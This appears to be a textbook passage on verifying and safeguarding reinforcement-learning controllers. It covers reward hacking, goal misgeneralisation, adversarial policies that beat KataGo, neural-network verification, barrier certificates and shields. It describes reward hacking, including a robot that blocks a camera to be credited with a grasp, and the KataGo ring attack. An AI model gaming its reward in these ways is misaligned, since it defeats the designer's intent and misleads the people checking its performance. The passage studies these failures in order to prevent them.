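Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give it a formal definition. They compare the true objective with the proxy, which is the reward the agent actually receives. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

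$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the reward and makes the real result worse.

The gearbox reward is hackable in this sense. Suppose one policy reaches 30 metres per second in 8 seconds by shifting twice in immediate succession, which R5 forbids, while another obeys R5 and takes 8.3 seconds. The first policy gets a higher reward, but an engineer who cares about R5 prefers the second.

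Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show how hard it is to tell a safe proxy from a hackable one. The robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic and bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because no choice of rooms earns more reward while giving the owner less. If it earns reward only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

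The safe proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns an average proxy reward of 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A robot that cleans only the kitchen earns no proxy reward but is worth 1, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may choose among all random policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist, but the designer still has to find one.

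In one case, a robot that had to grasp an object instead placed itself between the object and the camera, and was rewarded as if it had grasped it. Pan and colleagues wrote imperfect rewards for nine simulated settings and found reward hacking in five. Sometimes the reward and performance on the true objective rise together for much of the training before performance collapses and the reward keeps climbing, so an engineer who checks the policy early would see nothing wrong.

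The definition is strict, and Skalse and colleagues themselves call it "arguably too strict". A proxy counts as hackable even if training would never find the bad policy. It also counts if the true objective favours some policy that the agent is very unlikely to discover, and their example is a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also considers the definition too restrictive and argues that a good one needs a threshold for the true reward. In the version that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses, a proxy that correlates with the true objective is hackable only if the best policy under the proxy does worse, by the true objective, than a reference policy:

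$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^{*}_{\text{proxy}})<J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The paper proves that the rewards its method repairs are not hackable in this sense. How much that guarantee helps a safety engineer depends on how safe the reference policy is, because if that policy wrecks a gearbox once a month, the new one may too.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) tries to make the agent rely less on doubtful rewards. The method trains several networks to estimate the value of each action, and it gives a reward less weight when the networks' estimates differ widely or when annotators disagree widely about the reward. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in simple grid worlds, and also tested the method on simulated walking and hopping robots.

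Even the best case leaves about one incident in 16, and the annotators were simulated. The method also assumes that rewards are most wrong where the networks or annotators disagree most. It would not help with the missing penalty for R5, because if everyone who rates the gearbox forgets about double shifts, they will agree with one another and the agent will treat the reward as reliable.

Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward only to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment. Validation would be necessary even with a perfect reward, because a policy can get the maximum reward in training and still have learned the wrong thing.

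### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Distribution shift means that a policy is used in conditions that differ from those it was trained in. The policy may then lose its skill, as the simulated delivery drone did in strong winds. It can also remain just as capable but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. They trained it with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels where the coin could be anywhere.

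The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin. During training, moving right and getting the coin had earned the same reward, so training did not favour either. This failure differs from specification gaming, in which an agent scores highly by exploiting a flawed reward. Here the reward was correct, and the agent scored poorly on it despite having been trained on it.

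The problem can be hard to see from the score alone. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the standard agent was probably running into most of its coins by accident, though its score could be mistaken for partial success.

Langosco and colleagues formally separate a loss of skill from a wrong goal by comparing two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$. Either the agent is heading for some goal $R$, or it is following a fixed rule $d$ without any goal:

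$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the weight given in advance to each goal or rule. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward is low but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average higher than $p_{\text{dev}}$. On a small grid, a path leading straight to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so engineers can't simply run it on a drone.

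A wrong goal may be harder to notice than a loss of skill. Suppose a delivery drone trains only at sites where the landing pad is next to a red marker, and learns to land next to the marker. At a site with a red car parked across the street, it might descend smoothly onto the road. Its speed, tilt and motor commands would all look normal.

More varied training can fix the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of each level, and the agent found coins anywhere. The variety needed differs between tasks. In a maze where a mouse had to find cheese, the agent kept heading for the top right corner until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area. The engineer also has to know which feature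 to vary. Training on 100,000 different levels did not help while the coin's position stayed the same.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

A policy can have serious gaps even after training on a huge variety of situations. KataGo learned Go by playing against itself and is far better than any human. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second agent solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

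The attacking agent, or adversary, played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could not read KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies when planning its moves. An untrained adversary would have lost every game to full-strength KataGo and learned little, so Wang and colleagues started it against early, weak versions and moved it to stronger ones as it improved.

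The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until the result was settled, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They trained another adversary against the version with this rule, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured it. It won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring.

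The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. Its method is simple enough for people to copy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

Letting KataGo search further helped, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. A search that long takes more than an hour on good home hardware, whereas the Delft racing drone has two milliseconds to choose each command.

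KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original adversary soon won almost no games, but adversaries with further training won again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the second, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness.

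| Defence | Positions KataGo examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Ring positions in training, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | 512 | 81% |

All the adversaries in the table used some form of the ring attack, and the vision transformer also lost to it. The adversary in the last row needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat. The defences made attacks require more computing power, and Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might make KataGo impractical to exploit. But as of 2024, Tseng and colleagues had found no defence that withstood a newly trained adversary.

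We cannot infer from these win rates how often such a flaw would cause an accident by chance, because wind does not target a drone's weaknesses as an adversary does. But the win rates do show that excellent average performance does not limit how badly a policy can fail in particular situations. Such a failure can also go unnoticed for a long time. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

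People have used the ring attack to beat several strong Go programs besides KataGo, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. An engineer who adds a second neural network as a backup therefore can't assume that its weaknesses differ from those of the first.

### Replies to the objection

Defenders of RL can point out that an examiner can't trace a pilot's decisions to individual neurons either, and that airlines rely instead on training, tests and experience. The FAA's billion-hour limit applies to aircraft systems, not to pilots, so a policy that took over part of a pilot's job could face a stricter standard than the pilot did.

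Testing a person reveals more than testing a policy. An examiner who sees a pilot handle ten emergencies well can expect sensible behaviour in an eleventh, because people tend to fail in ways that other people recognise. The Go program KataGo passed every ordinary test of skill and then lost to a ring attack that a beginner could avoid. Tseng and colleagues note that a person can easily teach a novice the defence. KataGo's developers had to supply training examples, and the program learned to handle those shapes but still did not reliably recognise similar ones.

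A frozen network, like the frozen gearbox table, is a fixed mathematical function, so van Wesel and Goodloe conclude that absolute verification should be possible. They cite two companies, Goodrich and Barron Associates, that proposed replacing the lookup tables in aircraft fuel measurement with a neural network and verified the network. Engineers learn little about a network by reading code and counting executed lines, but they can prove mathematically that its output stays within stated limits.

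Engineers can also use explanation methods, which are meant to show why a network produced a particular output. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, these methods help developers investigate unexpected results and regulators decide whether to trust a system. But an explanation of one decision does not prove anything about the next one, and it can be hard to interpret. Langosco and colleagues mapped which parts of the screen most affected their CoinRun agent's estimate of future reward. The end wall appeared to matter more than the coin, but the maps could not rule out that the coin also mattered.

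Experiments were clearer. Langosco and colleagues compared the agent's estimates for 950 images with and without a coin, and found that the coin made no noticeable difference. They then made the end wall passable. The estimates were highest just before the wall, so an engineer relying on them would have expected the agent to stop there, but it ran straight through in all 114 tests in which it reached the wall.

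### Writing the specification

A proof also needs a precise statement of what the policy must do. Van Wesel and Goodloe, writing for NASA, say that getting this formal specification right is often the hardest part of applying formal methods to large industrial systems. They consider it almost impossible to specify a machine-learning program completely. One reason engineers use machine learning is that the desired behaviour is too complicated to program by hand, and it may be just as hard to specify.

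Engineers can reduce the problem by specifying only what must never happen. They can forbid a downshift in first gear without defining what makes every other gear change good. This works well for hazards already identified, but an engineer verifying KataGo before 2022 would have had little reason to write a requirement about rings of stones. Van Wesel and Goodloe warn that learning algorithms find solutions people would not consider, which makes it hard to rule out unexpected behaviour in advance.

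A broader requirement could cover the unexpected, but it may be too vague to prove. Van Wesel and Goodloe give the example "the agent should not behave erratically" and note that a more specific version may leave out some of the behaviour the original was meant to prevent. If an engineer replaces it with a limit of ten shifts per minute, the controller may be unable to shift when it needs to on a winding mountain road, but it can still change up in the middle of every bend on a gentler one.

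## Can a learned policy be proved safe?

Some requirements are easy to state precisely, and R1, which forbids a downshift in first gear, is one of them. If the gearbox sensors report speed and revs as continuous readings instead of whole numbers, an engineer can't check R1 by trying every state. But the frozen network is still a fixed function, so a computer can search for a reading that breaks the rule:

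$$\exists\,x\in X:\quad Q_{\text{down}}(x)\ \ge\ \max\big(Q_{\text{up}}(x),\,Q_{\text{stay}}(x)\big)$$

Here $X$ contains every combination of speed and revs in first gear. If the search finds such an $x$, the engineer has a counterexample to study. If it proves that none exists, R1 holds for all of the infinitely many readings in $X$.

### Two cases for every neuron

Each neuron in the network adds up its weighted inputs to get a number $z$, then outputs $\max(0,z)$. This kind of neuron is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. When $z$ is positive, the neuron is active and passes $z$ on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0.

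If the engineer knew which neurons were active, the network would reduce to a set of linear formulas, and the engineer could answer the question quickly with linear programming. But a neuron may be active for some readings and inactive for others, so each one can double the number of cases. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, prove that the problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, because the computer only has to run the network on it. Finding one can be as hard as solving any of a large family of puzzles for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. The proof builds logic out of neurons. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each 0 or 1, then

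$$1-\max\big(0,\,1-(a+b+c)\big)$$

equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it works as a logical "or". With enough of these pieces, a network can represent any puzzle of a standard type called 3-SAT, and a counterexample exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

This result is about the worst case. Many real networks are easier to verify because most of their neurons stay either active or inactive throughout the region the engineer cares about.

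### Bounds and branches

A verifier can avoid checking many cases by calculating limits on what the network can output. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron. Its limits are always valid, but they can be very loose. For example, if an input $x$ is between 0 and 1, ReLU($x$) is also between 0 and 1. Suppose the next layer subtracts one copy of ReLU($x$) from another. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies as independent, so it gives a range from −1 to 1.

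Loose limits can prevent a verifier from proving a true requirement, but they can't lead it to prove a false one.

Symbolic bounds are tighter because they express each neuron in terms of the input. For $x$ between 0 and 1, both neurons are active, so the verifier calculates $x-x=0$. If $z$ can be negative or positive, no single linear formula describes the neuron, so the verifier traps it between two straight lines. For $z$ between $l<0$ and $u>0$,

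$$\alpha z\ \le\ \text{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},$$

where the verifier can choose any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. If $x$ now ranges from −1 to 1, intervals again put the difference between −1 and 1. Symbolic bounds with the best slope put it between −0.5 and 0.5, which is better but still not exact.

Branch-and-bound removes the remaining error by splitting the problem into cases. If $x$ is at least 0, both neurons are active and the difference is $x-x=0$. If $x$ is below 0, both are inactive and the difference is $0-0=0$, so one split is enough to get the exact answer.

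To prove R1, the verifier tries to show that $Q_{\text{down}}$ stays below one of the other two values throughout first gear. Where the bounds are too loose to show this, it splits a neuron or a range of speeds into two cases and tries again on each. It can drop a case once the bounds are tight enough to prove R1 for it. In the worst case it still has to examine an exponential number of cases, but with good bounds it can rule out huge groups of them at once.

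### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

Katz and colleagues tried their method on networks for ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system tells an aircraft to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Its developers had used a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about fitting it into certified aircraft hardware. They replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs describe the distance between the two aircraft and their directions and speeds.

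Reluplex extends the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programming. While searching for a counterexample, it temporarily allows neurons' values to violate the ReLU rule, then repairs them one by one. It splits a neuron into two cases only when repairs keep failing. Often, only about 10% of the neurons needed splitting.

| Requirement | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit if the other aircraft is distant and much slower (lower scores are better) | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 4.6 days for the 41 proofs |
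| No "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| "Strong right" if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| No strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer | – |
| Only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" if the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11.1 hours |

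In simulations, the developers had already seen the problem in the last row, and they planned to retrain the network. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. The proofs went further, because simulation cannot rule out a bad input between the ones tried.

General-purpose tools did much worse. Katz and colleagues gave five of them eight easier queries, with a limit of four hours per query. Z3, the program that checked every arrangement of obstacles for the hand-written drone policy, solved none. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

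Engineers computed the table by dynamic programming, which works out the best action in each state of an MDP from the values of the states that can follow. They then trained these networks to reproduce the table, so the networks did not learn by trial and error. A verifier analyzes only the weights, so the same method works on a policy trained by RL. But the ACAS Xu engineers could also consult the table when they wrote requirements and interpreted counterexamples, and an RL policy usually has no such reference.

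### How far the tools have come

Developers of verification tools compete every year on a shared set of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each. The tools proved 139 requirements and found counterexamples to the other 47. The set contains the same ten properties that Katz and colleagues used, including those on which Reluplex ran out of time.

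The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines symbolic bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It adjusts slopes like $\alpha$ automatically to tighten the bounds.

A network with 300 neurons is small, and the results are weaker for large image classifiers. α,β-CROWN settled 80% of 200 problems with networks that recognise 100 kinds of object, and 38 of 60 problems in another set, for which the designer chose hard cases. Both sets require only that the network's answer stay the same when each pixel changes very slightly.

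So the number of cases is no longer much of an obstacle for a controller with a few inputs and a few hundred neurons. It is harder to determine what the machine does after it has followed the controller's commands.

### Following the closed loop

A proof that the ACAS Xu network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead doesn't show that the two aircraft will miss each other. That depends on how the aircraft responds and what the network advises next, throughout the encounter. The engineer has to verify the closed loop, which means the policy and the physical system together.

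Reachability analysis does this for a whole set of starting states at once. If $R_k$ is the set of states the system can be in at step $k$, the next set is

$$R_{k+1}=\{\,f(x,\pi(x),w)\;:\;x\in R_k,\ w\in W\,\}$$

where $f$ is the model of the physics and $W$ contains every disturbance the engineer allows for. The verifier bounds the policy's possible actions over $R_k$, applies the physics and encloses the result in a shape that is easy to store. If none of the shapes touches an unsafe state, the system is safe for as many steps as the verifier calculated. With continuous physics, it also has to enclose the states between steps.

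Every enclosure is a little too big, and the excess carries into the next step. Suppose a drone's height error is $x$, the policy commands a correction $u=-0.5x$, and the new error is $x+u$. The error halves at each step, so if it starts between −1 and 1, it lies within ±0.001 after ten steps. But a verifier that uses intervals treats $x$ and $u$ as unrelated. It adds a range of ±1 to a range of ±0.5 and gets ±1.5 after one step and about ±58 after ten, so it can't rule out a crash even though the drone settles at the right height.

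Better tools track how the action depends on the state, which removes the error entirely in this example. With a real policy and nonlinear physics, they can only approximate that dependence, so some error still builds up.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition between four tools on closed loops with neural-network controllers. One tool, CORA, proved 14 of its 23 problems, found violations in seven and left two unresolved. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that a quadrotor with 12 state variables reaches its target height and stays there over a five-second horizon.

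One of the unanswered problems involves a controller trained by RL to dock a spacecraft. The state has only four variables, two for position and two for velocity, and the spacecraft must stay within a speed limit for 40 seconds. The simulated runs looked stable, but the reachable set CORA computed "explodes over time". The problem leaves little room for error because, at one corner of the starting region, the spacecraft may already be moving at 98% of the speed limit.

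CORA did succeed with another RL controller, which steers a simple robot around an obstacle to a goal within six seconds. The proof took 412 seconds because CORA had to divide the problem into many smaller ones. The organisers also supplied a controller trained on whole sets of states instead of single points, which made it less sensitive to small differences in its input. CORA proved this controller safe in 2.3 seconds, about 180 times faster. An engineer who intends to verify a policy can therefore save time by choosing a training method that makes the proof easier.

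### Proving safety for all time

A reachable set covers only as many seconds as the verifier calculates. To prove that a system stays safe indefinitely, engineers look for a barrier certificate, a function $B$ that assigns a number to every state. For a system that moves in steps, it has to satisfy three conditions:

$$\begin{aligned}
B(x)&\le 0 &&\text{for every starting state}\\
B(x)&>0 &&\text{for every unsafe state}\\
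B(x)\le 0&\ \Rightarrow\ B\big(f(x,\pi(x),w)\big)\le 0 &&\text{for every state and allowed disturbance}
\end{aligned}$$

The system starts where $B\le 0$. By the last condition, no step can take it out of that region, so it always stays there. Since $B$ is positive in every unsafe state, the system never reaches one. The region where $B\le 0$ is therefore a safe set, and this particular policy keeps the system inside it.

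Suppose that, for the drone whose height error $x$ halves at each step, any error of 2 or more is unsafe. The function $B(x)=x^2-1$ meets all the conditions. It is at most 0 for starting errors between −1 and 1, it is at least 3 in the unsafe states, and halving $x$ never increases it. This proves that the drone stays safe forever, whereas the interval method failed after two steps.

Engineers can rarely guess a certificate for a real system, so researchers train a second neural network to act as $B$. A learner and a verifier take turns. The learner samples states and adjusts the weights until the conditions hold at all of them. The verifier then searches the whole state space for a state that breaks a condition. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its examples and trains again. If it proves there are none, the certificate is valid. The learner's mistakes can't make an accepted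 certificate invalid, because the verifier has checked it over the whole state space. The loop may run for days without finding a certificate, but this doesn't show that the policy is unsafe.

A failed check can mean either that the certificate is wrong or that the verifier's bounds are too loose. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a ReLU certificate to be valid, so its algorithm can refute a bad candidate as well as confirm a good one. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) combine training and verification. They train on sets of states and calculate the error so that it covers every state in each set. When the error reaches zero, the certificate is valid and needs no separate check.

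Another advantage of certificates is that they don't need the grid of states that some methods use to verify a property directly. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) notes that direct methods often suffer from the "curse of dimensionality". If a method divides each state variable into 100 intervals, two variables give 10,000 cells and six give a trillion. With a certificate, the verifier still has to show that the conditions hold everywhere.

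The 2026 competition of Ladner and colleagues included 12 certificate problems from a benchmark of control tasks with two to six state variables. Each problem combined the certificate, the policy and the physics in one large network. Three tools solved all 12, proving six certificates valid and refuting the other six. Six variables are enough for a simple vehicle model, but a quadrotor needs 12, and the policy that steered the InnoCube satellite took 39 inputs.

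### Random disturbances

A barrier certificate has to hold for every allowed disturbance, so it is no help if a rare gust really can cause a crash. In that case the engineer can try to prove that a crash is improbable. The tool for this is a supermartingale, a quantity that never rises on average. The engineer looks for a function $V$, never negative, such that

$$\begin{aligned}
V(x)&\le\varepsilon &&\text{for every starting state}\\
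V(x)&\ge 1 &&\text{for every unsafe state}\\
\mathbb{E}\big[V(x')\mid x\big]&\le V(x) &&\text{for every other state } x
\end{aligned}$$

where $x'$ is the random next state. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most $\varepsilon$.

To see why, suppose $V$ starts at 0.01 but the system has a 5% chance of becoming unsafe. If each run stops when it reaches an unsafe state, $V$ ends at 1 or more in 5% of runs and at 0 or more in the rest, so its average is at least 0.05. But the average started at 0.01 and never rises, so the chance of becoming unsafe cannot be 5%. The same argument rules out any chance above 1%.

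In wind, the last condition can be too strict. Suppose gusts add a random amount to the drone's height error at each step, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and that an error of 10 now counts as unsafe. The engineer tries $V(x)=x^2/100$. If the drone is exactly on target, $V$ is 0 and the next gust can only raise it. The engineer can allow $V$ to rise by a small amount $c$ per step on average, but the guarantee then weakens over time, because the limit on the probability of failure after $N$ steps is $\varepsilon+cN$. Here $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $c$ is 0.0001, so the limit is 2% after 100 steps. At ten decisions a second, it passes 100% after about 16 minutes and is no longer useful.

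The drone is much safer than that, because the gusts are tiny compared with the limit, and a better choice of $V$ would prove it. To support a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour at ten decisions a second, $c$ would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Finding a good $V$ by hand is hard, so researchers train networks to find it too. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) connects the certificates with value functions, which many RL algorithms already learn. Engineers can also require the system to reach a target with a given probability while avoiding unsafe states. $V$ then has to fall by a fixed amount on average at each step until the system reaches the target.

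### Calculating the exact probability

If the system has a finite number of states, probabilistic model checking can calculate the probability of failure directly, without a certificate. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied this method to an RL policy that orders platelets for a blood bank. Platelets expire within about five days, so ordering too many wastes them, but ordering too few can endanger patients.

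The state consists of the day of the week, the stock at each of five ages, any pending order, and a marker for whether the policy is about to order or patients are about to use the stock. Gross trained the policy with PPO, using a network with three layers of 256 neurons. A program then started from the initial state, ran the network to get its order, and recorded every state that could follow, with its probability. It repeated this for each new state until it found no more. Because the policy always makes the same choice in the same state, the result is a Markov chain, in which only chance determines what happens next. Storm, a model checker, can calculate the probability of any event in such a chain without sampling.

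The full MDP has 1,684,220 states, but the chain for checking shortages needed only 5,209. Storm calculated a 2.9% probability that the blood bank would run out of platelets within 200 steps (100 days). In about half of these cases, the stock had never dropped below five units before it ran out, so the staff would have had no warning.

For a probability this large, simulation would have done almost as well, since ten thousand runs would usually estimate it to within about 0.3 percentage points. Exact calculation is much more valuable for rare failures. Storm also computed the best possible ordering policy from the full MDP, and under that policy the probability of running out was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which no practical number of random runs could measure.

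In this comparison, the RL policy was about 90 million times as likely to run out. An engineer with this model would have no reason to use RL. Gross argues that solving the full MDP soon becomes impossible as the model grows, while checking one policy stays feasible for longer. That is plausible, but if the full MDP can't be solved, nobody can calculate how far the learned policy falls short of the best one.

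The method also lets an engineer test changes without retraining. Gross replaced all orders of 14 units with orders of six and ran the check again. The risks of a shortage and of a full store hardly changed.

COOL-MC requires a finite list of actions and a set of reachable states that fits in memory. A gearbox meets both conditions, but a drone that can tilt by any angle meets them only if the engineer rounds its state and actions. The proof then applies only to the rounded model of the drone.

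### Replacing the network with a tree

Engineers can copy the network's behaviour into a decision tree and verify the tree instead. A tree for the gearbox might test whether the car is in first gear, then whether the revs are above 5,200, and output "shift up" or "stay". Each path through the tests ends in a leaf with a single action.

To extract a tree, a program runs the network, records the states it visits and the actions it takes, and fits a tree to these examples. The first tree makes mistakes, which lead it into states the network never visited. The program therefore runs the tree, adds the actions the network would take in those states to the examples, and fits a new tree to the larger set. It can give extra weight to states where the network assigns very different values to the actions, since a copying mistake matters most there.

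To check R1, the engineer then only has to confirm that no leaf reachable from first gear gives the command "shift down". A tree with 1,000 leaves needs at most 1,000 checks, compared with up to 3 × 10³⁸ cases for the gearbox network. A reviewer can also read the rules and trace them to requirements, much as with ordinary code. Some researchers leave out the network altogether. Gross mentions that Genetti and colleagues used evolutionary computation to produce decision trees for managing supply chains.

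The proof applies to the tree, so the engineer has to install the tree instead of the network. A small tree may control the machine less well than the network, because it changes its action abruptly at fixed thresholds and needs many leaves to imitate a smooth curve. Trees also work poorly on camera images, where testing the brightness of one pixel reveals almost nothing.

### What a proof takes for granted

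A proof about a closed loop is only as good as its model of the physics. One problem in the competition of Sasaki and colleagues concerns a relative of ACAS Xu that tells pilots to climb or descend. The pilot may follow most of its instructions with any of three accelerations. When the aircraft was initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA proved that it would avoid a near collision if the pilot always chose the middle acceleration. With the same networks but the worst choice of acceleration at each step, CORA found a violation.

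Engineers can allow for errors in the model by including them in the set of disturbances, but a larger set makes the reachable sets grow faster. Another problem in the same competition, a simple model of a car, allows an error of only 0.0001 in one of its equations. The faults in InnoCube's reaction wheels, which sometimes did not respond to commands for several seconds, were far outside any such margin. The satellite's simulator did not include these faults, so a proof based on it would not have covered them.

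Conditions can also change after the proof. *VeRecycle* (2025) looks for ways to recover part of a probabilistic guarantee after a change such as a water spill.

The requirement itself may be wrong. Katz and colleagues checked whether ACAS Xu could ever rate "clear of conflict" as the worst possible advice when the other aircraft was distant and slow. They found that it could in 35 of the 36 networks they report on. They later decided this was acceptable, because the networks are meant to favour their previous advice. This mistake was noticed because it produced a false alarm, which somebody investigated. A requirement that is too weak is harder to notice, because the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to look at the requirement again.

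A proof may also cover only a small range of inputs. CORA proved that a controller could balance a pole on a cart, but only after the range of each of the four starting variables had been reduced to 40% of its original width. The proof therefore covers 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the original starting states.

Most verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the onboard computer rounds every result. If two actions have almost the same value, rounding can change which one is higher. Reluplex itself calculates with rounded numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that its answers are not strictly guaranteed. Ladner and colleagues needed a special rule for counterexamples that fail by less than 0.0001 when a standard program runs the network. An engineer can protect R1 by proving a stronger property, for example that the value of "shift down" is always at least 0.001 below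 the best alternative, and then showing that rounding errors are smaller than that margin.

Finally, the verifier is a large program that may contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner had one. A missing counterexample is less serious than a false proof, because it can't make an unsafe policy look safe. The competition includes networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples to catch tools that falsely report a proof. In the longer term, the organisers want each tool to write out its proof so that a separate program can check it.

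### Policies that see through a camera

The safety requirement itself is hard to write when a policy acts on camera images, because nobody can specify which combinations of pixel values show a child stepping into the road. Conditions such as "first gear" or "an aircraft within 500 feet" are easier to specify because an engineer can define them as ranges of numbers.

Researchers usually prove that small changes to a particular image don't affect the network's answer. For example, one set of problems in the 2026 competition tests whether an indoor robot's object-recognition network gives the same answer when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than the camera moves whenever the robot's motors vibrate.

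Another approach puts a second network in front of the policy to generate the images. Ladner and colleagues include a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera. A generator network takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and produces the image the camera might see. The verifier treats the generator and the controller as one network with four inputs. This makes the problem small enough to solve and lets the engineer state the requirement in terms of position and heading. But the proof covers only images the generator can produce, so if it never learned to produce images of sunlight reflecting off a wet taxiway, the proof doesn't apply in those conditions.

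## How does a shield block unsafe actions?

A proof about a learned policy covers only the version that engineers verified, so they need a new proof each time the policy changes. A shield avoids this problem because it checks actions instead of policies. Before training starts, a program works out which actions are safe in each state of a simple model. While the machine runs, the shield blocks all other actions. The policy can be a neural network of any size and can keep learning, since the shield's guarantee holds whatever action the policy proposes.

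For R1, the shield only has to discard any request to downshift in first gear. Other requirements are harder because the shield must step in before a violation becomes unavoidable, as it does for the car at 5,900 rpm on a steep hill.

### A game against the wind

Könighofer and colleagues compute a shield from a safety property and an abstract model of the environment. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. For a delivery drone that has to avoid buildings, the temperature and the delivery address are irrelevant.

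Some properties depend on earlier steps, so the model must record what happened in them. For R5, which forbids shifting at two consecutive steps, an engineer can add a marker for whether the car shifted at the previous step. This doubles the gearbox's states from 1,705 to 3,410. A shift made while the marker is on then leads to an unsafe state, which the shield handles like any other unsafe state.

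The program then treats the environment as an opponent in a game. The drone picks an action, and the wind can then produce any outcome the model allows. If the drone is safe against the worst wind the model allows, it is safe in any wind the model includes.

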